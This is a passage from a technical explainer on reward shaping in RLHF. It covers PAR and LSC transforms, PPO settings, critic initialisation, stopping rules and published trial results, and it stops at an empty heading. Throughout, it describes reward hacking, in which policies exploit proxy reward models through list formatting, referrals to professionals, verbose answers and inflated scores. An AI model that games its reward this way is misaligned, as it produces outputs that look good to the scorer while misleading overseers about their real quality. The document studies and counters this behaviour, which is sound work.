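The first row is the original example. At a KL weight of 0.005, the setting that Fu and colleagues use, PAR's factor is $e^{0.009/0.005}$, or about 6. This is far smaller than the raw score's factor but no longer negligible. In the repeated-comparison picture, an answer that wins 99% of its comparisons has a 13% chance of winning 200 in a row, while one that wins 99.9% has an 82% chance.

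PAR and LSC are nearly the same for strong answers but very different for weak ones. If one answer wins half its comparisons and another wins 5%, then at a KL weight of 1, LSC divides the weaker answer's odds relative to the stronger one by 10, while PAR divides them by only 1.6. Under PAR, a gain of one percentage point in win rate always adds the same amount of reward, while under LSC it adds more the weaker the answer is.

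### The LSC experiments

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM-2 model with PPO, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models with 220 million parameters. To detect reward hacking, they used both a much larger reward model, fitted to the same preference data, and a prompted PaLM-2 model that compared answers directly. To pass the larger reward model's test, an answer had to score above the 85th percentile of the SFT model's answers for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness.

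LSC won more often than the raw reward at every KL distance from the SFT model, according to both judges. This is good evidence for LSC because the runs were compared at equal distance instead of equal KL weight, so a stronger effective KL penalty can't explain the advantage.

As the theory predicts, the LSC policy produced fewer answers with very high scores and fewer with very low scores at matched distances. The drop in very low scores matters because a policy can raise the average raw reward by concentrating on prompts where reward is easy to gain, while answers to some other prompts get no better.

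The LSC policies also used two known tricks much less often. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores increasingly formatted their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores increasingly told people to consult a professional. Wang and colleagues measured the second trick by counting words such as "therapist", "lawyer" and "police".

LSC needed smaller KL weights than the raw reward to reach the same KL distance. For helpfulness, the weights ranged from about 0.02 to 0.14 with LSC and from 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw reward. Fu and colleagues ran LSC with a KL weight of 0.005, well below both ranges, which matters when comparing the two papers.

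It also matters for comparing LSC with PAR. Suppose the reference scores have a standard deviation of one point and PAR's reference sits at their mean. If LSC uses the 85th percentile as its reference, its slope for an average answer is 0.74, compared with 0.25 for PAR. For an answer three points above average, the slopes are 0.12 and 0.045. LSC's slope is therefore about three times PAR's at both levels, so at equal KL weights the penalty is only about a third as strong relative to the reward. A fair comparison would give LSC a larger KL weight.

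### Adding up several rewards

LSC has a clear advantage when an answer must satisfy several criteria. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities inside them:

$$\log\sigma(z_A) + \log\sigma(z_B) = \log\big(\sigma(z_A)\,\sigma(z_B)\big)$$

If the judgements on A and B are independent given the prompt and answer, the product of the two probabilities is the probability that the answer is good on both, so the sum of LSC rewards acts as a logical AND.

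Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum favours neither. With LSC and a KL weight of 1, training raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second by a factor of 1.8, because the first has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both qualities and the second has a 45% chance.

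A sum of PAR rewards is instead the expected number of criteria on which the answer wins. An answer with chances of 5% and 98% gets 1.03, so it ranks higher than one with chances of 50% and 50%, which gets 1.00. The balanced answer scores much higher under LSC, because its chance of passing both tests is 25%, compared with 4.9% for the other. Someone who wants an AND with a bounded reward could multiply the PAR rewards instead of adding them, although Fu and colleagues did not test this.

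Wang and colleagues tried summing squashed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, counting a win only if an answer beat the SFT model's median on both. They compared this with weighted sums of the raw scores, reporting results for the best weights. LSC did better both in PPO and in best-of-n selection from up to 191 answers. Squashing can affect best-of-n selection when rewards are summed, unlike with a single reward, because it can change which answer has the highest total.

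In PPO, LSC already beat the raw sum near the SFT model, where there was little reward hacking to prevent, so much of that gain probably comes from the AND. Further from the SFT model, the raw sum deteriorated and the gap widened. Raw sums seem especially prone to hacking. The policy trained on the raw sum pushed its harmlessness scores very high, then exploited the helpfulness reward model to make up for the lost helpfulness.

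### Testing "rise fast, then level off"

Fu and colleagues propose that the shaped reward should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually. They argue that low proxy rewards are relatively safe to optimise, while optimising high ones tends to lead to hacking. A sigmoid of the centred reward fits this rule, because training starts near $z = 0$, where the sigmoid is steepest.

They tested the rule with PPO on Gemma2-2B. The candidates included the sigmoid, tanh, $\sigma(2z)$, $\sigma(3z)$, a fifth-order polynomial that approximates a sigmoid, and a right-shifted sigmoid, $\sigma(3(z-3))$, chosen to break the rule. The right-shifted sigmoid is almost flat at the start, climbs steeply around $z = 3$ and then saturates. Training with it gave a lower win rate early on and reward hacking later.

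The slow start is easy to explain, since the slope at $z = 0$ is nearly 700 times smaller than the plain sigmoid's. The later hacking fits the calibration result. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a centred reward of about 1.4, and most of the shifted curve's rise lies between 2 and 4, where the reward model claims to be 88% to 98% sure. So the curve paid for exactly the scores that deserved least trust. (The correspondence is rough, because the calibration plot shows averages over many answers.)

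The test therefore gives more evidence about where the steep part should lie than about how steep it should be. Fu and colleagues chose the plain sigmoid but list how quickly the reward should rise and saturate as an open question. By the same calibration argument, a steeper curve might have suited their reward model better. At a centred reward of 1.4, the plain sigmoid has 64% of its maximum slope, while $\sigma(2z)$ has 22% and $\sigma(3z)$ has 6%. But steeper curves are more sensitive to a badly placed reference. If the reference score is off by one point, $\sigma(3z)$ keeps only 18% of its maximum slope, compared with 79% for the plain sigmoid.

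The rule also assumes that users see one sampled answer. If a product samples four answers and shows the best, only the top of the distribution matters. Balashankar and colleagues therefore apply a further function, $e^{10u}$, to the quantile $u$. Instead of levelling off, this function is flattest for poor answers and steepest for the best. Functions of this kind raised best-of-n win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation, compared with the best alternative. To resist attackers who retry a harmful request until they get a harmful answer, they use $-e^{-10u}$, which is steepest for the worst answers.

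The function's shape may affect the course of training more than the optimal policy. Matrenok and colleagues show that, for a small enough KL weight, every strictly increasing function of the quantile with a finite maximum leads to the same optimal policy. In preliminary runs, however, using the logarithm of the quantile made results slightly worse.

### What flattening costs

A reward function can rank all answers correctly and still teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a lower limit on the training time $T$ that a policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount:

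$$T = \Omega\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\big]^{-1/3}\Big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, and the variance measures how much the rewards of its answers to one prompt differ. If that variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound on the time grows tenfold. The bound holds for true quality as well as for the reward used in training. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

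Their experiment nearly tests squashing. They treated the scores of an open reward model, ArmoRM, as true quality, and made a copy that kept the order of all answers but moved their scores closer together. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, a critic-free algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. With all rewards on a common overall scale, the compressed copy had a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63, although they ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly.

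The policy trained on the perfectly accurate copy improved in true quality more slowly than those trained on less accurate models. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. With longer training, policies trained on the less accurate models stopped improving sooner and could get worse.

A sigmoid compresses rewards in the same way once it saturates. Suppose the proxy rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of one point. When the proxy rewards are centred on the reference score, the shaped rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.21. Once the policy's answers average five points above the reference, that falls to about 0.014. The variance is then more than 200 times smaller, and the lower bound on the time needed for further progress is about six times larger.

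Advantage normalisation offsets this shrinkage only if all prompts saturate together. If only some do, the others dominate the batch and the saturated prompts contribute almost nothing. The KL penalty doesn't shrink with the reward. At a weight of 0.005, two answers whose total log-ratios differ by 10 have penalties that differ by 0.05, several times the remaining reward spread of 0.014. The policy then mostly learns to stay close to the reference policy.

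Flattening the reward helps when high scores are untrustworthy, since it stops the policy from optimizing for them. It hurts when the reward model is still accurate at high scores, or when the policy starts far below the reference, where PAR is flat but LSC is not. LSC or a low reference therefore suits a policy that rarely beats the reference.

### A bounded reward for distillation

Unbounded rewards cause similar trouble in on-policy distillation, where a small student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model grades every token. The usual reward is $\log p - \log q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the token. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *PowerOPD*, measured rewards of almost −50, which arise when the student picks a token that the teacher considers nearly impossible. They replace the logarithms with powers:

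$$r = p^{\alpha} - q^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

This reward lies between −1 and 1 and always has the same sign as the original. Dividing it by $\alpha$ and letting $\alpha$ approach zero recovers the log-ratio.

With a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the log-ratio gave an average accuracy of 31.0% on maths benchmarks. Clipping the log-ratio to between −1 and 1 gave 32.1%, tanh gave 33.9%, and the best power, an $\alpha$ of 500, gave 36.0%. Subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation lowered accuracy to 17.0%, probably because the subtraction reversed the sign of some rewards. Gradient norms stayed around 0.3 with the power reward but spiked early to near 1,000 with the log-ratio.

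Zhao and colleagues conclude that a reward should be bounded by construction, not computed as a log-ratio and then squashed. Their results support this only in part. Powers from 0.1 to 100 gave results between 33.9% and 34.8%, hardly better than tanh. The larger gain at a power of 500 probably comes more from changing which tokens count than from the bound itself. A high power removes nearly all reward from tokens to which both models assign low probability, and even a probability of 0.6 falls to about 0.006 when the power $\alpha$ is 10.

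The objection to squashing afterwards doesn't apply to PAR. In distillation, the probabilities 0.002 and 0.0001 have the same log-ratio as 0.2 and 0.01, so tanh gives the same value for a rare token as for a common one. The difference between the probabilities is 0.0019 for the first pair and 0.19 for the second, so it does separate them. In a Bradley–Terry comparison, let $p$ be the chance that the policy's answer wins and $q$ the chance that the reference answer wins. Then $\log p - \log q$ is the centred reward $z$, and $p - q$ is $2\sigma(z) - 1$, which is PAR with one reference, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Because $p$ and $q$ add up to 1, $z$ determines both of them, so applying the sigmoid afterwards gives the same result as working with the probabilities from the start.

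## Running PPO with a shaped reward and deciding when to stop

Switching a PPO run to a shaped reward takes a few lines of code, because everything after the reward calculation stays the same. The change of scale needs more care, because PAR compresses a range of perhaps twenty points to one point, which affects the KL weight, the critic's starting point and how to read the training curves.

### One prompt through the procedure

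A PAR run with PPO goes in this order:

1. Before training, sample $M$ answers to every prompt from the reference policy, score them with the reward model, and store the answers and scores.
2. For each batch of prompts, sample answers from the policy and score them.
3. Subtract a length penalty from each score, if the run uses one.
4. Subtract each of the prompt's $M$ reference scores, which gives $M$ centred rewards.
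5. Apply the sigmoid to each centred reward and average the results.
6. Put this average on the answer's last token and charge every token its KL penalty.
7. Compute the returns and advantages, then update the critic and the policy.

In their pseudocode, Fu and colleagues sample new reference answers for each batch. Sampling them once and storing them takes less compute if training passes over the prompts more than once, and the stored answers can also be used to warm up the critic.

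Suppose the prompt is "Does cream soup freeze well?" and four reference answers score 2.0, 2.4, 2.6 and 9.0. The policy generates a 340-token answer, which the reward model scores at 4.4. Fu and colleagues subtract 0.01 points for every token beyond 300, so the score drops to 4.0.

| Reference score | Centred reward | After the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.881 |
| 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.832 |
| 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.802 |
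| 9.0 | −5.0 | 0.007 |

The shaped reward is the average of the last column, 0.63. Averaging the reference scores first would give a reference of 4.0, a centred reward of 0 and a shaped reward of 0.50, even though the answer clearly beats three of the four references. If the outlying reference had scored 20 instead of 9, averaging the scores first would give 0.06, while averaging the sigmoids would still give 0.63. A single outlier can shift PAR's reward by at most $1/M$, but it can shift the mean reference score by any amount.

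If the log-ratios of the 340 tokens add up to 10 and the KL weight is 0.005, the total KL penalty is 0.05, which lowers the answer's total reward from 0.63 to 0.58 before discounting. If the critic predicted 0.55 just before the last token, that token's advantage is about 0.08, and PPO makes it slightly more likely.

PAR starts at an average of 0.5, so the average over the first batch is an easy check on the setup. The length penalty has to be off for this check, because it applies only to the policy's answers. With 1,000 prompts the standard error is at most 0.016, so an average of 0.6 means that something is wrong. Most likely, the policy's answers and the reference answers were generated with different prompt templates or sampling settings.

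Subtracting the length penalty before the sigmoid makes it weakest for long answers with very high scores, the ones most likely to be verbose hacks. A 500-token answer loses two points. If its centred reward was 1, the shaped reward falls from 0.73 to 0.27, but if its centred reward was 6, the shaped reward falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. Subtracting a penalty after the sigmoid would avoid this, though the shaped reward would then no longer be a probability.

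### Which settings carry over

The table lists the settings of Fu and colleagues, with advice on reusing them that follows from how each setting works.

| Setting | Value | In a new run |
|---|---|---|
| KL weight | 0.005 | Retune first |
| Discount factor γ | 0.999 | Consider 1 for long answers |
| λ for advantages | 0.95 | Keep |
| Policy clipping ε | 0.2 | Keep |
| Policy learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Retune for a different model |
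| Critic learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Raise if the critic lags |
| Reference answers per prompt | 10 | One is usually enough |
| Length penalty | 0.01 per token beyond 300 | Retune to the reward model's scale |
| Replay buffer | 4 batches | Keep, or update on fresh batches |
| Sampling | temperature 0.9, top-k 50, top-p 0.9 | Use the same for references and policy |

Both learning rates rise from zero over the first tenth of an epoch. The policy's learning rate and clipping range don't need retuning just because the reward is smaller, since advantage normalisation removes the overall scale.

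The replay buffer stores four batches. At each step it swaps the newest batch for one chosen at random, so PPO trains on data that is four steps old on average.

An earlier version of the paper gives $\gamma$ as 1 instead of 0.999. The difference is noticeable for long answers, since 0.999 leaves the first token of the soup answer with 71% of the final reward. Discounting also slightly favours answers that end sooner under PAR, whose rewards are positive, and answers that end later under LSC, whose rewards are negative. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes both effects.

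### How much stronger the KL penalty becomes

The KL penalty competes with the reward, so its effective strength depends on the slope of the squashing function $f$. A weight $\beta$ on the shaped reward acts locally like a weight of

$$\beta_{\text{raw}} = \frac{\beta}{f'(z)}$$

on raw scores. For the sigmoid, $f'(z) = \sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$.

| Centred reward | Value of one more raw point | Raw weight equivalent to 0.005 |
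|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.75 |

The effect is fourfold at the centre and 150-fold five points above it. With several references, the slope is the average across them. That average is 0.10 for the soup answer, so the penalty acts like a raw weight of about 0.05.

Someone who has a good KL weight for raw scores can convert it for PAR before training by multiplying it by the average slope of the PAR reward at the start of the run. This slope is the average of $p(1-p)$ over all pairs of reference answers to the same prompt, where $p$ is the predicted chance that one answer beats the other. It is about 0.18 if each prompt's scores have a standard deviation of one point, and about 0.12 if they have a standard deviation of two. A raw weight of 0.05 then becomes 0.009 or 0.006. The converted weight matches the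 raw one only at the start, because PAR's effective penalty grows as the scores rise.

One can also choose the KL weight $\beta$ by deciding how far the policy may move from the reference policy. The average PAR reward starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so even reward hacking can't raise it by more than 0.5. A policy whose KL divergence from the reference exceeds $0.5/\beta$ therefore scores lower on the training objective than the reference policy. The limit is 100 nats per answer at a weight of 0.005 and 10 nats at 0.05. Raw scores give no such limit unless one knows their maximum.

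A published KL penalty weight is of little use without knowing the reward scale. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested many PPO settings on seven-billion-parameter models and found that a KL penalty, weighted at 0.05, was critical for long, stable runs. It notes that Anthropic had used a weight of 0.001 and seen no significant effect.

### Starting the critic on the right scale

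Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model makes sense with raw scores. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) recommends it because it can greatly improve the first gradients. In the paper's example, the answer scores 4.5, and a copied reward model already produces numbers of about that size. With PAR, however, the critic should start near 0.5.

The mismatch can reverse the training signal. Suppose two answers to a prompt score 3 and 5 and the reference answer scores 4, so the shaped rewards are 0.27 and 0.73. If the copied critic still predicts raw scores just before the last token, its values are about 3 and 5. The last-token advantages are then −2.73 and −4.27, so the better answer gets the lower advantage. Subtracting the batch mean doesn't change their order. Value clipping prolongs the problem, because a critic that can move only 0.2 per batch needs about 18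 batches to get from 4 to 0.5.

Fu and colleagues initialize the critic from a copy of the reward model and don't describe resetting it. Their PAR runs still trained well, so the mismatch between the critic's initial values and the shaped reward doesn't prevent successful training. Their critic's learning rate is about 17 times the policy's, which probably lets the critic adjust before the policy has changed much.

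A copied reward model has a second fault, unrelated to scale. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) describes it in models that reason at length before answering. A reward model is trained to score only finished answers, and it tends to give unfinished ones lower scores the less complete they are. When it is used as a critic, its predictions therefore rise as an answer proceeds, regardless of the answer's quality. PPO treats each rise as a positive advantage. These advantages add up along the answer, so early tokens get the most undeserved credit. In the experiments, answers became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell.

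The simplest remedy for the scale problem is to replace the critic's last layer, which turns its internal features into a number, with one that has zero weights and a constant of 0.5. The critic then keeps what the reward model has learned about text, and its predictions start at the right average. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar method for raw scores, in which the critic started from the reward model without its last layer and trained for 50 iterations while the policy stayed frozen. Compared with a critic started from the SFT model, this critic had larger losses at first, but after about 20 iterations it had lower losses and led to higher rewards.

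Training the critic before the policy fixes both faults. Yuan and colleagues sample answers from the frozen SFT model, fit the critic to the full returns, and save it once its loss and explained variance are good enough. They write that both should be low, but a good critic has high explained variance. *VAPO* (2025) uses the same steps.

A PAR run can train the critic before the first policy update without sampling new answers, if it has stored at least two reference answers per prompt. It treats each reference answer as if the policy had just generated it, compares it with the others for that prompt, and trains the critic on the resulting shaped rewards. The KL penalties are all zero because the policy hasn't changed yet. Ten references give ten training examples per prompt.

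Yuan and colleagues also use a $\lambda$ of 1 for the critic's targets while keeping 0.95 for the policy's advantages. Many PPO programs use one $\lambda$ for both, and at 0.95 only 0.6% of the final reward directly reaches a token 100 places earlier. The critic loss given earlier already avoids this because it fits the critic to the full return. The two changes together raised the score on problems from a US school maths contest from 5.6 to 49.0.

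Other evidence for warming up the critic is less dramatic. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* found that starting the critic from the reward model or from the SFT model gave similar results, but that training the critic first made PPO more stable. In *T1*, the explained variance of a critic without a warm-up started at −33.6 and was below zero at 30 of 58 logged steps. With a warm-up, it never fell below zero and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86, although that run also used different tasks and a more detailed reward. In smaller runs, doubling the ratio of the critic's learning rate to the policy's from 10 to 20 raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat, so a better critic doesn't always make a better policy. None of these tests used PAR, where the change of scale is an extra reason to warm up the critic.

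### When predicted preferences stop matching the judge

The reward model's predicted preference tracks the judge's win rate only up to about 0.8. Above that, Fu and colleagues saw the win rate drop suddenly with reward transforms other than PAR. PAR largely avoided the drop by keeping the prediction from rising much further. With methods that alter the reward model itself, such as averaging the weights of several reward models, predictions and win rates showed no clear relation.

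The overconfidence comes partly from how reward models are trained. If a reward model assigns probability $p$ to the correct ranking of two answers, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to their score gap has magnitude $1-p$. This never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even when the ranking is already correct. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities drifting to 1 as a common failure of these models. PPO makes the overconfidence worse because the policy starts to write answers unlike any the reward model was trained on.

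Human-labelled pairs that the reward model has not seen can reveal whether it is overconfident. If it predicts a 90% preference for answers that people prefer 75% of the time, halving all its scores corrects the prediction exactly, because the log-odds of 90% are twice those of 75%. But the policy must then gain 2.8 raw points instead of 1.4 to reach a predicted preference of 0.8, so the sigmoid flattens later and leaves more room for reward hacking. Halving the scores also halves the sigmoid's slope at the centre, which doubles the effect of the KL penalty relative to the reward there. And a correction fitted to old answers may not hold for the ones the policy learns to write.

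The threshold of 0.8 is specific to one reward model and one judge. A new project should find its own threshold by doing a short trial run and having a judge compare a dozen of its checkpoints with the SFT model. The trial should use raw scores, because a PAR run may never reach the region where the predictions fail.

### Stopping at the plateau

In a PAR run, the average shaped reward on held-out prompts climbs from 0.5 and then levels off. By then the rewards for many answers are saturated, and further training improves the answers little, even as scored by the reward model. The policy still keeps changing, partly because advantage normalisation magnifies the remaining differences. These changes carry some risk of damage, so the plateau is a sensible time to stop.

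A flat shaped-reward curve doesn't prove that quality has held. If the average answer's proxy reward goes from five points above the reference to ten, the shaped reward rises too little to notice on a chart, even though the policy could have changed a great deal. Plotting the proxy reward next to the shaped reward makes this rise visible. An average can also stay level while answers to some prompts get better and others get worse. Even if both curves are flat, they come from the same reward model, which may score a reward-hacking answer as highly as the legitimate one it replaced.

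Fu and colleagues used PAR to train Meta's Llama3-8B on a public set of helpfulness comparisons. The win rate stayed above 60% from about step 10,000 to step 30,000, but signs of hacking appeared towards the end of training. They suspect this happened because the sigmoid had come close to its upper limit. Stopping while the win rate was above 60% would have avoided the hacking, but someone who watched only the shaped reward would have had little warning.

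The better stopping signal is the win rate from a judge not used in training. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping rules in a simulated computing cluster where 60% of the RLHF runs ended in reward hacking. A rule that stopped a run when its training loss levelled off caught 38% of the hacking runs and stopped 25% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped a run after its held-out evaluation score fell twice in a row caught 99% of the hacking runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones.

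These figures make the second rule look better than it is. The simulation assumes that the loss levels off at about the same time in healthy and hacking runs, so the first rule had to fail. It also assumes that quality falls by 10 to 30 points after its peak, which is easy to detect. When the standard deviation of the evaluation noise rose to 0.12, the two-fall rule caught only 70% of hacking runs and stopped 14% of healthy ones. Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%, because few evaluations remained after the peak.

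Fu and colleagues evaluate every tenth of an epoch on up to 256 prompts. The standard error of a win rate is then about three percentage points, so a fall from 70% to 67% could be chance. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint reduces the noise. Saving every checkpoint lets you return to the best one, since a rule that waits for the win rate to fall twice always stops after it.

Metrics that are easier to collect can help monitor a PPO run between judged evaluations. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* found that neither the reward nor the training loss showed whether PPO was going well. In runs that collapsed, KL divergence rose, answers became longer, and the policy's perplexity fell, meaning that its wording became more predictable. Length and perplexity also changed early in runs that stayed stable, so a small shift in either is not by itself a sign of collapse.

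Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure how far each answer's representation inside the reward model lies from those of the SFT model's answers. They flag an answer if an SFT answer would have less than a 1% chance of lying that far away. Answers that GPT-4 identified as hacked were clearly separated from the SFT answers, so training can be stopped when the share of flagged answers rises. The method relies on a reward model trained to discard information irrelevant to preferences, and hacked answers may not stand out in an ordinary reward model.

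### Symptoms and what to change

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Critic loss stays above 0.25, or explained variance below 0 | Critic still on the raw scale, or large KL penalties in its targets | Reset its last layer and warm it up; inspect the summed KL terms |
| Many saturated answers in the first batches, high and low alike | Reward model's scores are widely spread | Divide the scores by a constant |
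| Most answers saturated on one side from the start | Reference too low or too high | Check templates and sampling; choose another reference |
| Shaped reward stays near 0.5 and KL divergence near 0 | KL penalty too strong, or learning rate too low | Lower the KL weight, then raise the learning rate |
| Answers shrink soon after the start | Critic favours early tokens | Warm up the critic; use λ = 1 for its targets |
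| Answers lengthen while the win rate stalls | Reward model favours length | Penalise length after the sigmoid |
| Win rate falls twice while the shaped reward is level or rising | Reward hacking | Return to the best checkpoint; raise the KL weight or collect new preference data |
| Win rate and shaped reward fall together | Training has become unstable | Lower the policy's learning rate; make fewer updates per batch |

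A workable definition of saturation is a shaped reward above 0.95 or below 0.05, which with one reference means a centred reward above 2.9 or below −2.9. If the scores for each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, about 4% of answers are saturated at the start. With a standard deviation of three points, about half are, and the policy learns little from those answers. If the saturated share starts low, it is normal for the share of answers above 0.95 to rise as the policy improves, provided the judged win rate rises too.

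## What trials under PPO and A2C found

Most of the direct evidence for PAR comes from its developers, Fu and colleagues, who ran two trials. The first compared PAR with eight alternatives on one small model, and the second compared it with unshaped rewards on four models.

### Nine rewards for one small model

The first trial trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback Binarized, a public set of answer pairs whose preference labels come from GPT-4's ratings. Fu and colleagues dropped long examples and pairs in which the preferred answer did not have the higher rating, leaving about 33,000 examples. Each policy trained for one epoch, with a default KL weight of 0.005. The table shows the final checkpoints' results.

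| Method | How it changes the reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Answer length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Averages the sigmoid of the centred reward over ten references | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |
| Min–max | Rescales by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of five reward models into one | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.7 |
| SFT model | No PPO training | 50.0% | 899 | 4.6 |
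| LSC | Takes the log-sigmoid of the reward minus the 85th percentile of reference scores | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Unshaped | Uses the proxy reward as it is | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Standardising | Subtracts the running mean and divides by the running standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Clipping | Keeps the reward within one running standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
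| ODIN | Trains separate outputs for length and quality, and uses only the second | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.4 |
| Regularisation | Adds a squared penalty when training the reward model | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.4 |

The AlpacaEval win rates are against the SFT model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and are adjusted for answer length. Lengths are in characters. Each MT-Bench item has a question and a follow-up, and the judge scores the answers from 0 to 10.

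PAR came first on both benchmarks and had the highest final win rate on the trial's own test prompts. Its lead over min–max scaling is less certain than its lead over the other methods. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and much of the 3.8-point gap between the two could be due to chance. Fu and colleagues also report only one figure per method, with no spread across random seeds.

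LSC did better than its length-adjusted win rate suggests. Before the adjustment, it beat the SFT model 53.8% of the time, and it also scored higher on MT-Bench. But its answers were 73% longer, and the adjustment removed its lead. LSC's developers used larger KL weights, so this trial probably understates its performance.

ODIN is meant to stop policies from earning reward through length, yet its policy wrote the longest answers of all, about 900 tokens at roughly four characters per token. If the answers were as long during training, the length penalty subtracted about six points from each, and the rest of the reward still outweighed it. Presumably the quality output was independent of length only for ordinary answers, and the policy had begun writing very different ones.

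Fu and colleagues then ran the three best methods for a second epoch. The win rates of min–max scaling and WARM fell, while PAR's stayed high. WARM's drop makes sense because averaging five reward models can cancel some of their individual errors but leaves the score unbounded. The policy can still exploit flaws in the averaged model, and a second epoch gives it more time to find them.

### What the zeros say about the setting

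Five of the nine methods produced policies that almost never beat the SFT model. A policy that had only become wordy would still win sometimes, so these policies must have broken down almost completely. This suggests that the trial restrained its policies very weakly, and that it tested which methods avoid this breakdown under weak restraint more than which method gives the best model in a well-tuned run.

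The KL penalty also differed in strength between methods. As the previous section explained, squashing makes the same KL weight at least four times as strong relative to the reward. PAR therefore had both a bounded reward and a stronger penalty, and the trial can't separate their effects. Some of the other results are also consistent with a stronger penalty helping. Min–max scaling strengthened the penalty and did well, while LSC strengthened it less than PAR did and finished in between. WARM is harder to explain this way, because nothing in its design strengthens the penalty and it still finished well above the SFT model. Better reward models can therefore help even in this setting.

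The table's most obvious omission is unshaped reward with a KL weight of 0.1. Fu and colleagues had already trained such a policy for their test of reward ceilings, and benchmarking it would show how much of PAR's lead remains when the unshaped run has a sensible KL penalty.

The results also depend on the choice of checkpoint. Fu and colleagues evaluated every policy on the benchmarks after one full epoch, although they had saved ten checkpoints. A policy that improved for a third of the epoch and then collapsed scores zero, just like one that never improved. They acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is keeping the policy good for longer, which matters a lot to a team that can judge only a few checkpoints but much less to one that judges all ten and keeps the best.

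### Four models under PPO and A2C

The second trial used the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic. Filtering left about 43,000 training examples. GPT-5-nano judged the answers to 256 test prompts. To save computation, Fu and colleagues compared PAR only with unshaped reward. They also included DPO, which has no reward to shape, as a baseline.

| Model | PPO, unshaped | PPO, PAR | A2C, unshaped | A2C, PAR |
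|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Win rate declines slowly after about 10,000 steps | Win rate rises steadily | Collapses after about 17,000 steps; win rate ends at 40% | Win rate near 74% |
| Gemma2-9B | Collapses after about 2,600 steps; win rate falls to 0 | Stable | Collapses after about 3,400 steps; win rate falls to 0 | Stable, with modest improvement |
| Llama3.1-8B | Collapses after about 2,600 steps | Win rate stays above 60% | Stable | Stable |
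| Qwen3-4B-Base | Improves gradually | Improves gradually | Stable, with little improvement | Stable, with little improvement |

Unshaped training went wrong in five of the eight cases, and PAR prevented the failure in all five. It brought no clear benefit in the other three. PAR therefore serves more to prevent failures than to improve training in general, and it is unlikely to help much when unshaped runs are already stable.

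Training can also stay stable without improving the model much. With Gemma2-9B under A2C, PAR prevented a collapse and the proxy reward kept rising, but the win rate improved only modestly. Without reward shaping, the win rate was around 50%, no better than the SFT model, even before the run collapsed.

The collapses came early. A step in these curves appears to be one training prompt, because the runs that lasted a tenth of an epoch ended after roughly 4,300 steps. If so, Gemma2-9B went from working to losing every comparison within fewer than 4,000 prompts. Such quick failures suggest that the updates were too large for the model, a problem that a lower learning rate might also have fixed.

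The learning rates make it hard to tell why some runs stayed stable. Llama3.1-8B collapsed under PPO at a policy learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ but stayed stable under A2C at half that rate. The smaller steps could explain the difference just as well as the change of algorithm. Gemma2-9B also had its rate halved for A2C and still collapsed, so smaller steps don't prevent collapse in every model. Qwen3-4B-Base had the same learning rates as Llama3.1-8B and never collapsed. Fu and colleagues suspect that earlier training on reasoning makes Qwen3 less sensitive to the form of the reward, but they don't test this.

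The second trial also qualifies the suspicion about the weak KL penalty in the first. Fu and colleagues say they changed only the learning rates and training lengths, which would leave the KL weight at 0.005. Yet unshaped PPO declined only slowly on Gemma2-2B this time and did fine on Qwen3-4B-Base. A weak KL penalty therefore allows a breakdown but does not guarantee one, because the data, the reward model and the base model also matter.

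### Where DPO did better

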